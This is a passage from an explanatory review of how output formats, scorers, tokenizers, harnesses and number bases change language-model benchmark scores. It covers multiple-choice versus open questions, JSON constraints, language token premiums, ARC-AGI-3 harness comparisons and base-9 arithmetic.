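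This supports Hua and colleagues' use of a judge, which had the answer key. Switching from a Google judge to an OpenAI one barely changed their ARC results. Their judge did less well on NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, but the human graders often disagreed with each other there too. A judge with a key may also be easy to fool. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether such a judge accepts vague answers or several answers at once.

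### The same question with and without options

Removing the options changes the task, because the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave 220 questions to five leading models of early 2026, both with and without options. Three of the five benchmarks measure safety-related behaviour: whether a model gives in to a user's opinion (sycophancy), relies on social stereotypes (BBQ) or repeats common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The other two test knowledge. The table shows the percentage of safe or correct answers.

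| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 |

Four of the five scores differed by about 5 to 20 points between multiple-choice and open questions. Models looked safer but less knowledgeable on open questions. Their ranking also changed. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple choice, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% on open questions.

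The scoring changed along with the format, so we can't conclude that options make models behave worse, for instance by putting the flattering answer in front of them. A program extracted the letter from the multiple-choice answers, while a model judge marked the open ones with separate instructions for each benchmark. Suppose a model behaves safely 90% of the time in both formats, and the judge wrongly passes half of its unsafe open answers. The open score would be 95%, five points above the multiple-choice score, with no difference in behaviour. A check of 30 open answers on BBQ found no lenient marks, but the sample was small and came from one benchmark, and a model did the checking.

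Part of the fall on MMLU came from three questions that referred to options no longer shown to the model. Some of the failed answers were requests for the missing information. Excluding those three questions reduced the advantage of multiple choice in single calls to the models from 8.8 points to 6.0.

Gringras gives examples of how scoring alone can distort results. A mistake in the program that extracted answers created a false gap of 48 points, which was discovered only when someone read the answers next to their scores. In the main part of the study, a scorer that searched for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

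The options can also disappear without the tester noticing. The main study used *scaffolds*, programs that call a model several times and combine the results. One had the model split each question into smaller ones, answer these separately and then choose a final answer. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points overall and the TruthfulQA score from 83.5% to 64.2%. Two other scaffolds, which kept the question whole, lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 points.

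In the logs, the smaller questions almost never included the original options. When Gringras put them back in a test on 200 questions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which could explain part of the recovery. Even so, much of the loss probably came from the missing options, and someone who saw only the first result might have blamed the scaffold for making the models less truthful.

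### How options can raise a score

The simplest way is guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share *p* of the questions and guesses at random among *k* options on the rest, then

score = p + (1 − p)/k.

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows 72% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score 79% on average. Guessing also makes format effects look smaller. If adding commas to the numbers raises the share of sums a model can solve from 72% to 90%, its score will rise from 79% to 92.5%, or 13.5 points instead of 18. Scores rise further if the model can rule out wrong options, since eliminating two of the four gives it a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

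Options can also help a model solve the problem. A model asked which number makes 3x + 7 equal 52 can try each option until 15 works, without rearranging the equation. If it calculates 14.8, which isn't among the options, it can pick the nearest one or redo the calculation.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) estimated the combined size of these effects by running 27 models on 15 benchmarks and subtracting the benefit of random guessing. A model that scores 60% on open questions should score 70% with four options if it guesses only when it doesn't know the answer. If it scores 90%, the options have added 20 points beyond the benefit of guessing.

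Nearly every model gained more from seeing the options than guessing would explain. Before correcting for guessing, models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning. OpenAI's o3 must have gained less, since it scored 77% without options. Picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without. A fixed program marked the open answers and may have widened the gap by rejecting some correct ones.

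The options alone may even give away the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give 10%. MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder and has up to ten options per question, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the additional wrong options, which seem to differ in style from the right ones. The experiment shows that the options contain clues, but not that ordinary models rely on them. Without the special training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

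Adding "none of the above" is a popular remedy that makes the clues less useful, but it introduces its own format effect. When Raman and colleagues hid the questions, reasoning models chose this option 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. In their written reasoning, the models often treated it as the likely answer to a trick question.

Open questions avoid these problems, but many multiple-choice questions can't be used without their options. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond because they were too vague or had several right answers. On the remaining GPQA questions, scores fell by more than 20% in the open form. The best of the 17 models reached 60%, and some models changed rank. Converting an old benchmark this way therefore gives a better measure of whether models can produce answers, but on a narrower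 set of questions.

### How output rules can lower a score

Programs that use a model's answers often need them in a fixed layout such as JSON. A tester can ask for the layout in the prompt, or enforce it by blocking every token that would break it. Enforcement guarantees that a program can read the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) offers an explanation for why a rigid output format can hurt small models. They often need to write down intermediate results, and the format may leave no suitable place to do so. A model may then give a wrong answer in correctly formatted JSON, which a tester could easily mistake for a lack of ability.

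Results for GPT-4o-mini fit this account. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on hard MATH problems was about 60% when it reasoned in ordinary text. A setting that required only valid JSON lowered accuracy by nine points, which was not statistically significant, while detailed JSON instructions lowered it by 26. Accuracy fell to 10% when the interface forced the model to reply by calling a function. The model then filled in the function's fields without reasoning first, so the 10% reflects the missing working more than the notation.

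Other studies disagree on whether requesting a format or enforcing it lowers accuracy more. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models with four output formats and found that most of the loss came from the request in the prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the reverse in three open models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Because the second study tested so few models, Llama-3.1-8B alone accounts for most of the disagreement.

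In both papers, how much accuracy is lost by requiring a set answer format depends on the model. In *The Format Tax*, most open models lost accuracy, but recent closed ones lost almost none. Letting a model reason freely and convert its answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. Better descriptions of the format and worked examples did not eliminate it.

### Repairing the scorer or reporting a range

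Testers who find that a score depends on the format can start by marking the saved answers again with a better scorer, which doesn't require running the model again. This isn't possible with log-likelihood scoring, which produces no written answers to mark.

If the differences disappear, as they nearly did for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, repairing the scorer is enough. The original range of 25% to 90% reflected the scorer's mistakes and almost nothing about the model. Reading some of the answers also helps. *Inference for Reasoning Models* at first recorded an accuracy of 27.2% for Qwen3-8B because a limit cut off the model's reasoning.

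If scores still differ between formats after rescoring, it is useful to report their range, especially when comparing models with similar scores. Sclar and colleagues recommend a range for such comparisons and for claims about general abilities, but they accept a single format for a product that will always use it. The gap between the best and worst format tends to grow as testers try more formats. In about 17% of the tasks in their study, going from 10 to 20 formats would be expected to widen the gap by at least five points. A range therefore means little unless testers state how many formats they tried, and the standard deviation is easier to compare between studies. On a test like GPQA, it would also help to report how many questions changed from right to wrong, because the average can hide this.

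A range is less suitable for combining multiple-choice and open-ended scores, because the gap between them partly reflects the difference between recognising an answer and producing one. An average of the two would measure neither ability. Raman and colleagues suggest having the model reason before it sees the options, then scoring its own answer and the option it chooses separately.

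## Gaps between languages and test set-ups in published benchmarks

Most published scores come from tests in which nobody varied the format on purpose. For example, a developer reports lower accuracy in Telugu than in English, or two laboratories run the same benchmark through different software and get different results. Comparing such scores is much like comparing children in China and the United States, whose schools and homes differ as well as their number words. The scores show how large the gap is for someone who uses the model in those languages or set-ups, but measuring how much of it comes from format requires holding the other differences constant.

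### The same sentence in more tokens

Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, measured how many tokens the same content takes in different languages. They used about 2,000 sentences that translators had put into 200 languages, and calculated a *premium* for each pair of languages:

premium = tokens in language A ÷ tokens for the same text in language B.

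The premium was as high as 15, and it was above 4 for some language pairs even with tokenizers that make each character or byte a separate token. One reason is that UTF-8, the usual text encoding, uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Thai or Telugu one. Byte-pair encoding can widen the gap because it merges frequent strings, and most of the text used to build these tokenizers was English.

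Developers charge by the token, so languages that need more tokens for the same text also cost more to use. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) examined OpenAI's models in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more and got worse results.

Newer tokenizers have reduced these premiums. OpenAI's announcement *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) compared token counts for the same short text in several languages. The Telugu version took 159 tokens with the old tokenizer and 45 with the new one, while the English version went from 27 to 24. The premium for Telugu therefore fell from 5.9 to 1.9.

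### Token counts and the amount of training text

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports typical language gaps. GPT-4 scored 85.5% on MMLU in English, 77.5% in Welsh, 71.8% in Thai and 62.0% in Telugu. MMLU has four options per question, so if GPT-4 guessed at random on every question it couldn't answer, it could answer about 81% of the questions in English and 49% in Telugu. That gap is about 31 points, compared with 23.5 in the raw scores.

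Telugu's high token count relative to English and its low score could both result from a shortage of Telugu text on the internet. When a language has little text online, the tokenizer tends to have few merges for it and the model tends to get little training in it. Its token counts would then be high and its scores low even if the extra tokens did no harm. OpenAI also used a translation program for the questions, and these programs tend to make more mistakes in such languages, which could lower scores further.

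The same problem affects *The Token Tax* by Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who tested ten models on exam questions in 16 African languages. For every model and every subject, accuracy was lower in languages that needed more tokens per word. This makes token counts useful for predicting where a model will do badly, but it doesn't show whether a better tokenizer would raise the scores. Reasoning models did better than the others in all the languages and had smaller gaps between languages, so at least part of the gap in the other models did not reflect a fixed limit.

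Some language pairs suggest that the amount of text isn't the only cause. There is far more Thai than Welsh on the internet, yet GPT-4 did almost six points better in Welsh. The tokenizer could explain this, since Welsh uses the Latin alphabet and takes fewer tokens. However, Welsh also shares many words with English, and its translations may have been better.

Arnett and Bergen (2025) went further towards separating the two causes in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* They compared languages such as English with languages such as Turkish, which build long words from many parts and which models usually predict less well. Some languages and scripts need more bytes to express the same thing, so training sets with equal numbers of bytes can hold different amounts of content. When Arnett and Bergen corrected for this and matched the size of the training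 sets, the gap shrank more than it did when they tested any other explanation. They found some evidence that tokenization quality mattered, but none that cutting words at the boundaries between their meaningful parts helped.

This is the best evidence that the amount of text matters more than the tokenizer. But it concerns how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how well they answer exam questions, and the languages still differed in other ways.

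Ghosh and Jyothi's experiment with different splits held the training text constant, but it couldn't show how much Hungarian would gain from a tokenizer that encoded it in fewer tokens. Measuring that would require training two models on the same multilingual text with tokenizers that differ only in how many merges they give to Hungarian.

### Grid puzzles as text and as images

The puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, contain almost no language. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the second grid follows from the first by a rule such as "extend every line to the edge" or "keep only the largest shape". The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

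People see the grids as pictures. Language models have usually received them as rows of digits, one for each colour. Here are two small grids, each with a line of three cells in colour 3:

| | Vertical line | Horizontal line |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Second row | 0 3 0 | 3 3 3 |
| Third row | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 |

In a picture, a horizontal line is a vertical line turned on its side. As text, the vertical line becomes 030 030 030 and the horizontal one 000 333 000, so only the horizontal line's cells stay together. In a grid 30 cells wide, two cells that touch vertically are 30 places apart in the text. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes could also merge neighbouring cells into one token, unless the tester separates them.

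In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that this order mattered. Given 50 of the easiest ARC puzzles as text grids, GPT-4 solved only 13. It did much better on puzzles with a single row, and nearly twice as well on ARC puzzles when a separate program first listed the objects in each grid. The list helps partly by solving some of the puzzle, since deciding which cells form an object can be a large part of an ARC puzzle.

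An image keeps neighbouring cells together, but the model has to recover the exact position and colour of each cell. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) tried to separate this perception step from reasoning. In the first stage, a model described each image on its own, so it couldn't use one image to work out what mattered in another. In the second stage, a model looked for the rule using only the descriptions. This method did much better than showing the model all the images at once, and a manual check of the models' written reasoning attributed about 80% of the failures to perception.

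The 80% figure depends on where one draws the line between seeing and reasoning, because a description such as "a red square inside a blue frame" has already grouped the cells into objects. The share may also be different for ARC itself, since the study used three simpler sets of ARC-style puzzles.

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. With text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied more often than people's on superficial patterns that happened to give the right grid. With images, accuracy fell sharply, although many of the stated rules were the intended ones. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore overrate the models' grasp of the rules with text and underrate it with images. This is consistent with the idea that much of the models'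 difficulty with images comes from reading the grid or filling in the answer rather than from reasoning.

These studies used models from 2025 or earlier. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

### One model, three set-ups

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the model receives a 64 × 64 grid of colour codes and a list of legal actions at each step, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline, so a model can lose points for wasted moves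 even if it wins.

A *harness* is the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games in July 2026 with ARC Prize's harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two features of the harness made the model forget what it had learned:

- It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving a record of past moves and brief notes.
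- It dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell there is room for at most 42 of them.

OpenAI kept the reasoning between moves and replaced the deletion with *compaction*, which summarizes a conversation when it gets too long. The model still received the grids as text, but its score rose to 38.3% and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

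Zeng and colleagues changed much more. Their harness has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The table shows the results for the same model on the same public games.

| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| Harness by Zeng and colleagues | 95.35% |

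The last figure is somewhat too high for a fair comparison, because Zeng and colleagues reran, with more reasoning, every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. But that could hardly account for the 57-point gain over OpenAI's settings.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet distinguished between the second and third set-ups. He accepts general settings that all customers can use, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. He conceded that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", which he was willing to accept if testers report the settings and the cost. His rule makes sense for a test of how well a model handles something new, since people who design a harness for these games supply part of the solution.

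The comparison in that article's headline is also flawed because it uses scores from two different sets of games. OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games, while the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was its official score, which ARC Prize bases on semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games with the official harness, against 13.3% on the public ones, so the two sets are not equally hard.

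Reading the game logs does not always reveal a problem like this. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the testers wrote a winning strategy for each game and had AI agents compare it with the models' reasoning. This comparison can show where a model went wrong, but a model that has lost its plan may look like one that can't plan. OpenAI distinguished the two by rerunning the games with the reasoning kept.

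### What the November 2026 scores answer

*ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the two set-ups ARC Prize now uses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize published the first large comparison of the two in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
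|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

More reasoning seems to matter a great deal with the Standard harness, but it makes almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning switched off. Scores close to 100% leave little room for improvement, but the harness may also change the purpose of the extra reasoning, since a model that has lost its earlier thoughts needs to work the game out again before each move.

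In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this score to a run with a provider adapter. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up. ARC Prize's list gives 97.72% for Fable, presumably with the provider adapter, since the leaderboard uses only two set-ups.

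| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% |

Fable leads Astra by almost nine points in the Standard column. Astra leads by just over two in the other column, where both models score so close to the maximum that the test barely distinguishes them. Comparing Astra's 100% from that column with Fable's 79% from the Standard column would put OpenAI's model 21 points ahead.

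The 100% score is the better measure of whether GPT-6.2 Astra can work out these games. It can, so the 30 points it loses on the standard set-up don't show an inability to explore or plan. The 100% score is also the better guide to what customers will get with the settings that OpenAI recommends and uses in its own products.

The 70.3% measures only how well the model plays when it can keep just its own notes from its earlier thinking. That would matter to a customer whose software discards the reasoning. It is also the fairer comparison with Fable's 79%, because both models worked under the same rules. But OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning in the conversation, so losing it may hurt them more than a model with different training. Neither column separates a model's ability from the effect of its set-up.

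Measuring progress over time requires comparing scores from the same set-up. TNW admits that its own coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November. That is still very fast, but a reader of the first comparison would think the model alone had taken the benchmark from almost unsolved to finished in two months.

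The difference between these set-ups is less purely one of format than a difference in commas or scripts. Commas don't change the information in a sum, but the Standard harness removes information that the model had already worked out. After the first move, the two set-ups are therefore not informationally equivalent in Larkin and Simon's sense.

### Papers that leave out the set-up

ARC Prize publishes its set-ups and costs, so readers can interpret such comparisons themselves. Readers often can't do this with academic papers. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a research database for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 evaluated a model and met their criteria. The audit covers medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

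| What Gringras and Salahshoor looked for | Share |
|---|---|
| Full papers that state when the tests took place | 18.4% |
| Full papers on reasoning models that state whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Abstracts on reasoning models that state this | 2.2% |
| Abstracts that draw conclusions about "AI" in general | 52.5% |

The last figure is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 47.3% to 57.9%. The 2.2% matters less than it seems to, because abstracts are short and readers can check the paper. The 21.2% is harder to excuse, because whether a model can reason in writing affects how well it performs with an awkward format. Without that detail, readers can't tell whether two papers tested the same thing.

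Many papers also tested weak models. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far these models were behind the best model available at the time, using an index that combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150 points. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The size of that gap is uncertain because few papers give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of them. For the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. It may be smaller because the estimated dates for other papers are too late, which would make their models look more outdated than they were, or because researchers who report dates also take more care to use recent models.

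*Frontier Lag* also illustrates how small losses compound. If a test has nine shortcomings, such as a lack of tools or a poor prompt, and each leaves 95% of the model's performance, together they leave 0.95⁹, or 63%. At 90% each, they leave 39%. Like the toy model of reading and solving, this calculation multiplies the factors and assumes they are independent.

A second example uses published scores on a coding benchmark to get a figure of about 12% of what a leading model can do. This figure is less reliable, as Gringras and Salahshoor partly acknowledge, because four of its factors compare different models as well as different set-ups. The factor for tools, for instance, compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, so some of the loss attributed to tools may be a difference between the two models.

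Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such details. They did not rerun any of the tests, so the audit doesn't show how many of the papers would have reached a different conclusion with a newer model or a better set-up.

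## When a failure in one format counts against ability

When a model solves problems in one format but fails the same problems in another, readers may be unsure what the result means, even if the paper describes its set-up in full. Some researchers would conclude that the model has the ability and that the second format interfered. Others would say that the ability includes handling new formats, and that the success may only reflect practice with the familiar one.

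### Ability that a test hides

The first view draws on a distinction from linguistics. *Competence* is what someone knows, and *performance* is what they do with it on a particular occasion. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should make the same distinction when they compare machines with people. One of his examples is babies, who stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to expect unsupported objects to fall. They still drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may be because they can't control their hands well.

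On this view, a failure counts against ability once the tester has removed the obstacles that might explain it. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that could be because of the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn it is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack a capacity for language. Firestone describes a similar result for image-recognition networks, which could not learn to tell whether two simple shapes were the same. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still performed close to chance after a million.

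Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, apply this thinking to language models. They use *task demands* to mean challenges unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure, and distinguish them from difficulty. For example, larger numbers make an addition problem more difficult, while presenting the same problem as a story or a picture changes its task demands.

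In one of their questions, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the demanding version, the model had to write the price of the coat. In the less demanding version, the researchers compared the probability the model gave to the right answer, $1.50, with the probability it gave to the tempting wrong one, $3. Across four kinds of ability, models scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the gap was largest for models that were small or had little training. A demanding format can therefore make a small model look further behind larger models than it is.

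The less demanding version isn't always the fairer one, though, because options allow guessing and may contain clues.

### Ability as coping with change

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested the opposite worry, that models may look more capable than they are because they were trained on the usual version of a task. They changed one rule in each of 11 tasks. For example, they asked about a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, and a version of chess in which the knights and bishops swap starting positions. A model should do about as well as before if its method is general, and worse if its method only fits the usual rules.

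All four models in the study generally did worse. When GPT-4 judged whether four-move chess openings were legal, it was right 87.8% of the time with the normal starting position and 53.6% after the swap, where guessing would give 50%. It reliably stated where the pieces started.

Wu and colleagues accept the distinction between competence and performance. They suspect that people would also do worse under new rules when rushed, but could cope with enough time. They also found that models better at the usual version of a task tended to be better at the changed one, so they describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum.

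The two views mainly disagree about how much help a fair test may give. Someone looking for hidden competence is willing to translate a problem into a format the model knows, while someone testing flexibility thinks the model should be able to do that translation itself.

### One sum in base 9

Arithmetic in base 9 is a good test case because it can look like either a new notation or a new task. In base 9, 27 + 35 = 63. Seven plus five is twelve, or one nine with three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 makes 6.

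| | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Written sum | 27 + 35 | 27 + 35 |
| Numbers it refers to | Twenty-seven and thirty-five | Twenty-five and thirty-two |
| 7 + 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Written answer | 62 | 63 |

If the problem is to add twenty-five and thirty-two, writing it in base 9 as 27 + 35 changes only the notation. Anyone who knows the rule can convert the numbers to decimal, get 57, and convert that back to 63. But if the problem is what to write after "27 + 35 =", switching to base 9 changes the task, because the right answer is 63 instead of 62 and the solver has to replace familiar facts such as 7 + 5 = 12.

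Wu and colleagues take a position in between. They consider the general method the same, since people add column by column and carry in both bases, but the correct answers differ. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) treats Wu and colleagues' base-9 problems as a plain change of rule. The model doesn't have to infer any hidden facts, so a failure shows little about counterfactual reasoning that requires such inference.

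Unlike the other changes of notation discussed so far, such as Devanagari digits, base 9 changes the arithmetic. It keeps the same symbols but changes their place values, so a model receives "27 + 35" as the same tokens whichever base the prompt specifies. Awkward token boundaries therefore can't explain why the sum is harder in base 9.

Addition in base 9 is not much harder in itself than in base 10. When we add two random digits, we carry 45% of the time in base 10 and 44% in base 9. Wu and colleagues concede that there may be no objective way to match the difficulty, since sums are slightly longer in base 9, and base 11 has an extra digit to learn.

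In other calculations the base matters much more. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) trained small models on formulas such as 3n + 1, using numbers written in different bases. Tripling 3333 in decimal gives 9999, but tripling 3334 gives 10002, because a carry from the last digit runs through the whole number. This can't happen in base 6. Tripling any digit leaves a 0 or a 3 in its column, and the carry from the right is at most 2, so their sum is at most 5 and never produces another carry.

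The models needed far fewer example numbers to learn 3n + 1 in base 6 than in base 8. For 5n + 1, the bases divisible by 5 were the easy ones, and base 6 was as hard as base 8. Carries do not fully explain these differences, since base 6 was also much easier than bases 12 and 24 for 3n + 1, although carries are equally simple in all three. Still, the results show that changing the base can change how hard a calculation is to learn, so a gap between bases isn't always caused by difficulty reading an unfamiliar notation.

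### From GPT-4 to newer models

The table shows how often GPT-4 correctly added two-digit numbers in five bases. The last row comes from a separate check of whether it understood the base, which asked for the number after a given one. In base 9, for example, 30 comes after 28.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for working | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
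| Step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Step by step, after 16 solved examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Next number | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 correctly gave the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases, so it usually understood the instruction. Misunderstanding the base could explain only a small part of the drop in addition accuracy, unless the model lost track of the rule during the longer calculation.

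Practice probably explains more. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. It may have seen many of the two-digit decimal sums before, as there are only 8,100 possible pairs. But it also added four-digit numbers correctly 83.4% of the time in decimal, against 14.6% in base 9. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so it can't have memorised most of those answers. It more likely had a procedure for long sums that relied on decimal facts, such as 7 + 5 = 12.

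GPT-4 may also have converted both numbers to decimal, added them with its usual 98% accuracy, and converted the result back. If so, 73% accuracy on each conversion would be enough to produce its score, since 0.73³ × 0.98 is about 0.38. Wu and colleagues discuss a similar possibility in a music task, where a model might recall a melody in its original key and then transpose it. They argue that relying on this extra step may itself be a sign of overfitting to the familiar version. That is a fair argument if the test is meant to measure flexibility, but a model that makes conversion mistakes may still be good at addition.

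The jump after 16 examples supports the first view more than Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They emphasise that a gap remained and that the improvement was levelling off. But 16 examples can't supply the answers to thousands of other sums, so GPT-4 must already have been able to carry out most of the procedure, and the examples helped it do so more reliably.

Later models have done better. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all the simple puzzles by Bhattacharya and colleagues, whether or not the numbers were in base 10.

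Longer calculations in unusual bases have remained difficult, at least for smaller open models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight reasoning models problems with numbers of one to ten digits and let them try each problem 32 times. Every model solved every decimal addition at least once, but the models left an average of 40% of base-7 multiplication problems unsolved. These two results differ in operation as well as base, but the models also left fewer problems unsolved in decimal multiplication than in base-7 multiplication.

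### Number codes inside models

If we could see how a model adds, we might learn whether it uses the same method for several formats. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) offers some evidence on how the number base used in training affects a model's internal representation of numbers. The study trained models to add numbers of up to six digits in base 10, 15 or 16. It then used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal states.

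Probes could perfectly read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 in the base-10 model, and after division by 3, 5 and 15 in the base-15 model. The study explains this with the Chinese remainder theorem. A decimal digit's remainders after division by 2 and 5 together identify it. For example, 7 is the only decimal digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

Sixteen can't be split this way because its factors, such as 2 and 8, are not independent. For example, 3 and 11 are both odd and both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 8, so these remainders don't distinguish them. The base-16 model did no better than random guessing. The text still contained the information, since the last digit of a base-16 number shows whether it is odd or even, but apparently nothing led the model to build this kind of code.

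This suggests why a model trained mostly on decimal text may struggle in base 9. Codes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 fit the decimal system, but a column in base 9 requires the remainder after division by 9. Without a ready-made code for that remainder, the task would be harder, but the model could still follow the rules digit by digit or convert to decimal.

The study can't show whether one mechanism serves several bases, since each model learned only one. A probe can also find information that the model never uses. A better test would disrupt the internal representation a model uses for decimal addition and check whether its base-9 sums also fail. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they removed the signs of rebuilt words to see whether models needed them. If the base-9 sums were still correct, the model would have to be using a separate method for them. If they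 failed, we still wouldn't know whether the model had a general method for addition or was converting everything to decimal first.

### Signs that the format is at fault

When the mechanism is unclear, researchers have to judge from the pattern of scores. The most obvious sign of a representation problem is that the score recovers when the same content is re-encoded, as when Zheng and colleagues regrouped the digits for Llama-3.1-8B and nearly doubled its accuracy. But a new encoding can also solve part of the task for the model. Rewriting the base-9 sum in decimal as 25 + 32 would restore most of GPT-4's accuracy by removing everything that makes base 9 difficult. That would confirm that GPT-4 can add in decimal, but not show whether it can use base 9. The digit lists that helped most in *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* solve less of the task, because the models could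 already translate many of the scripts.

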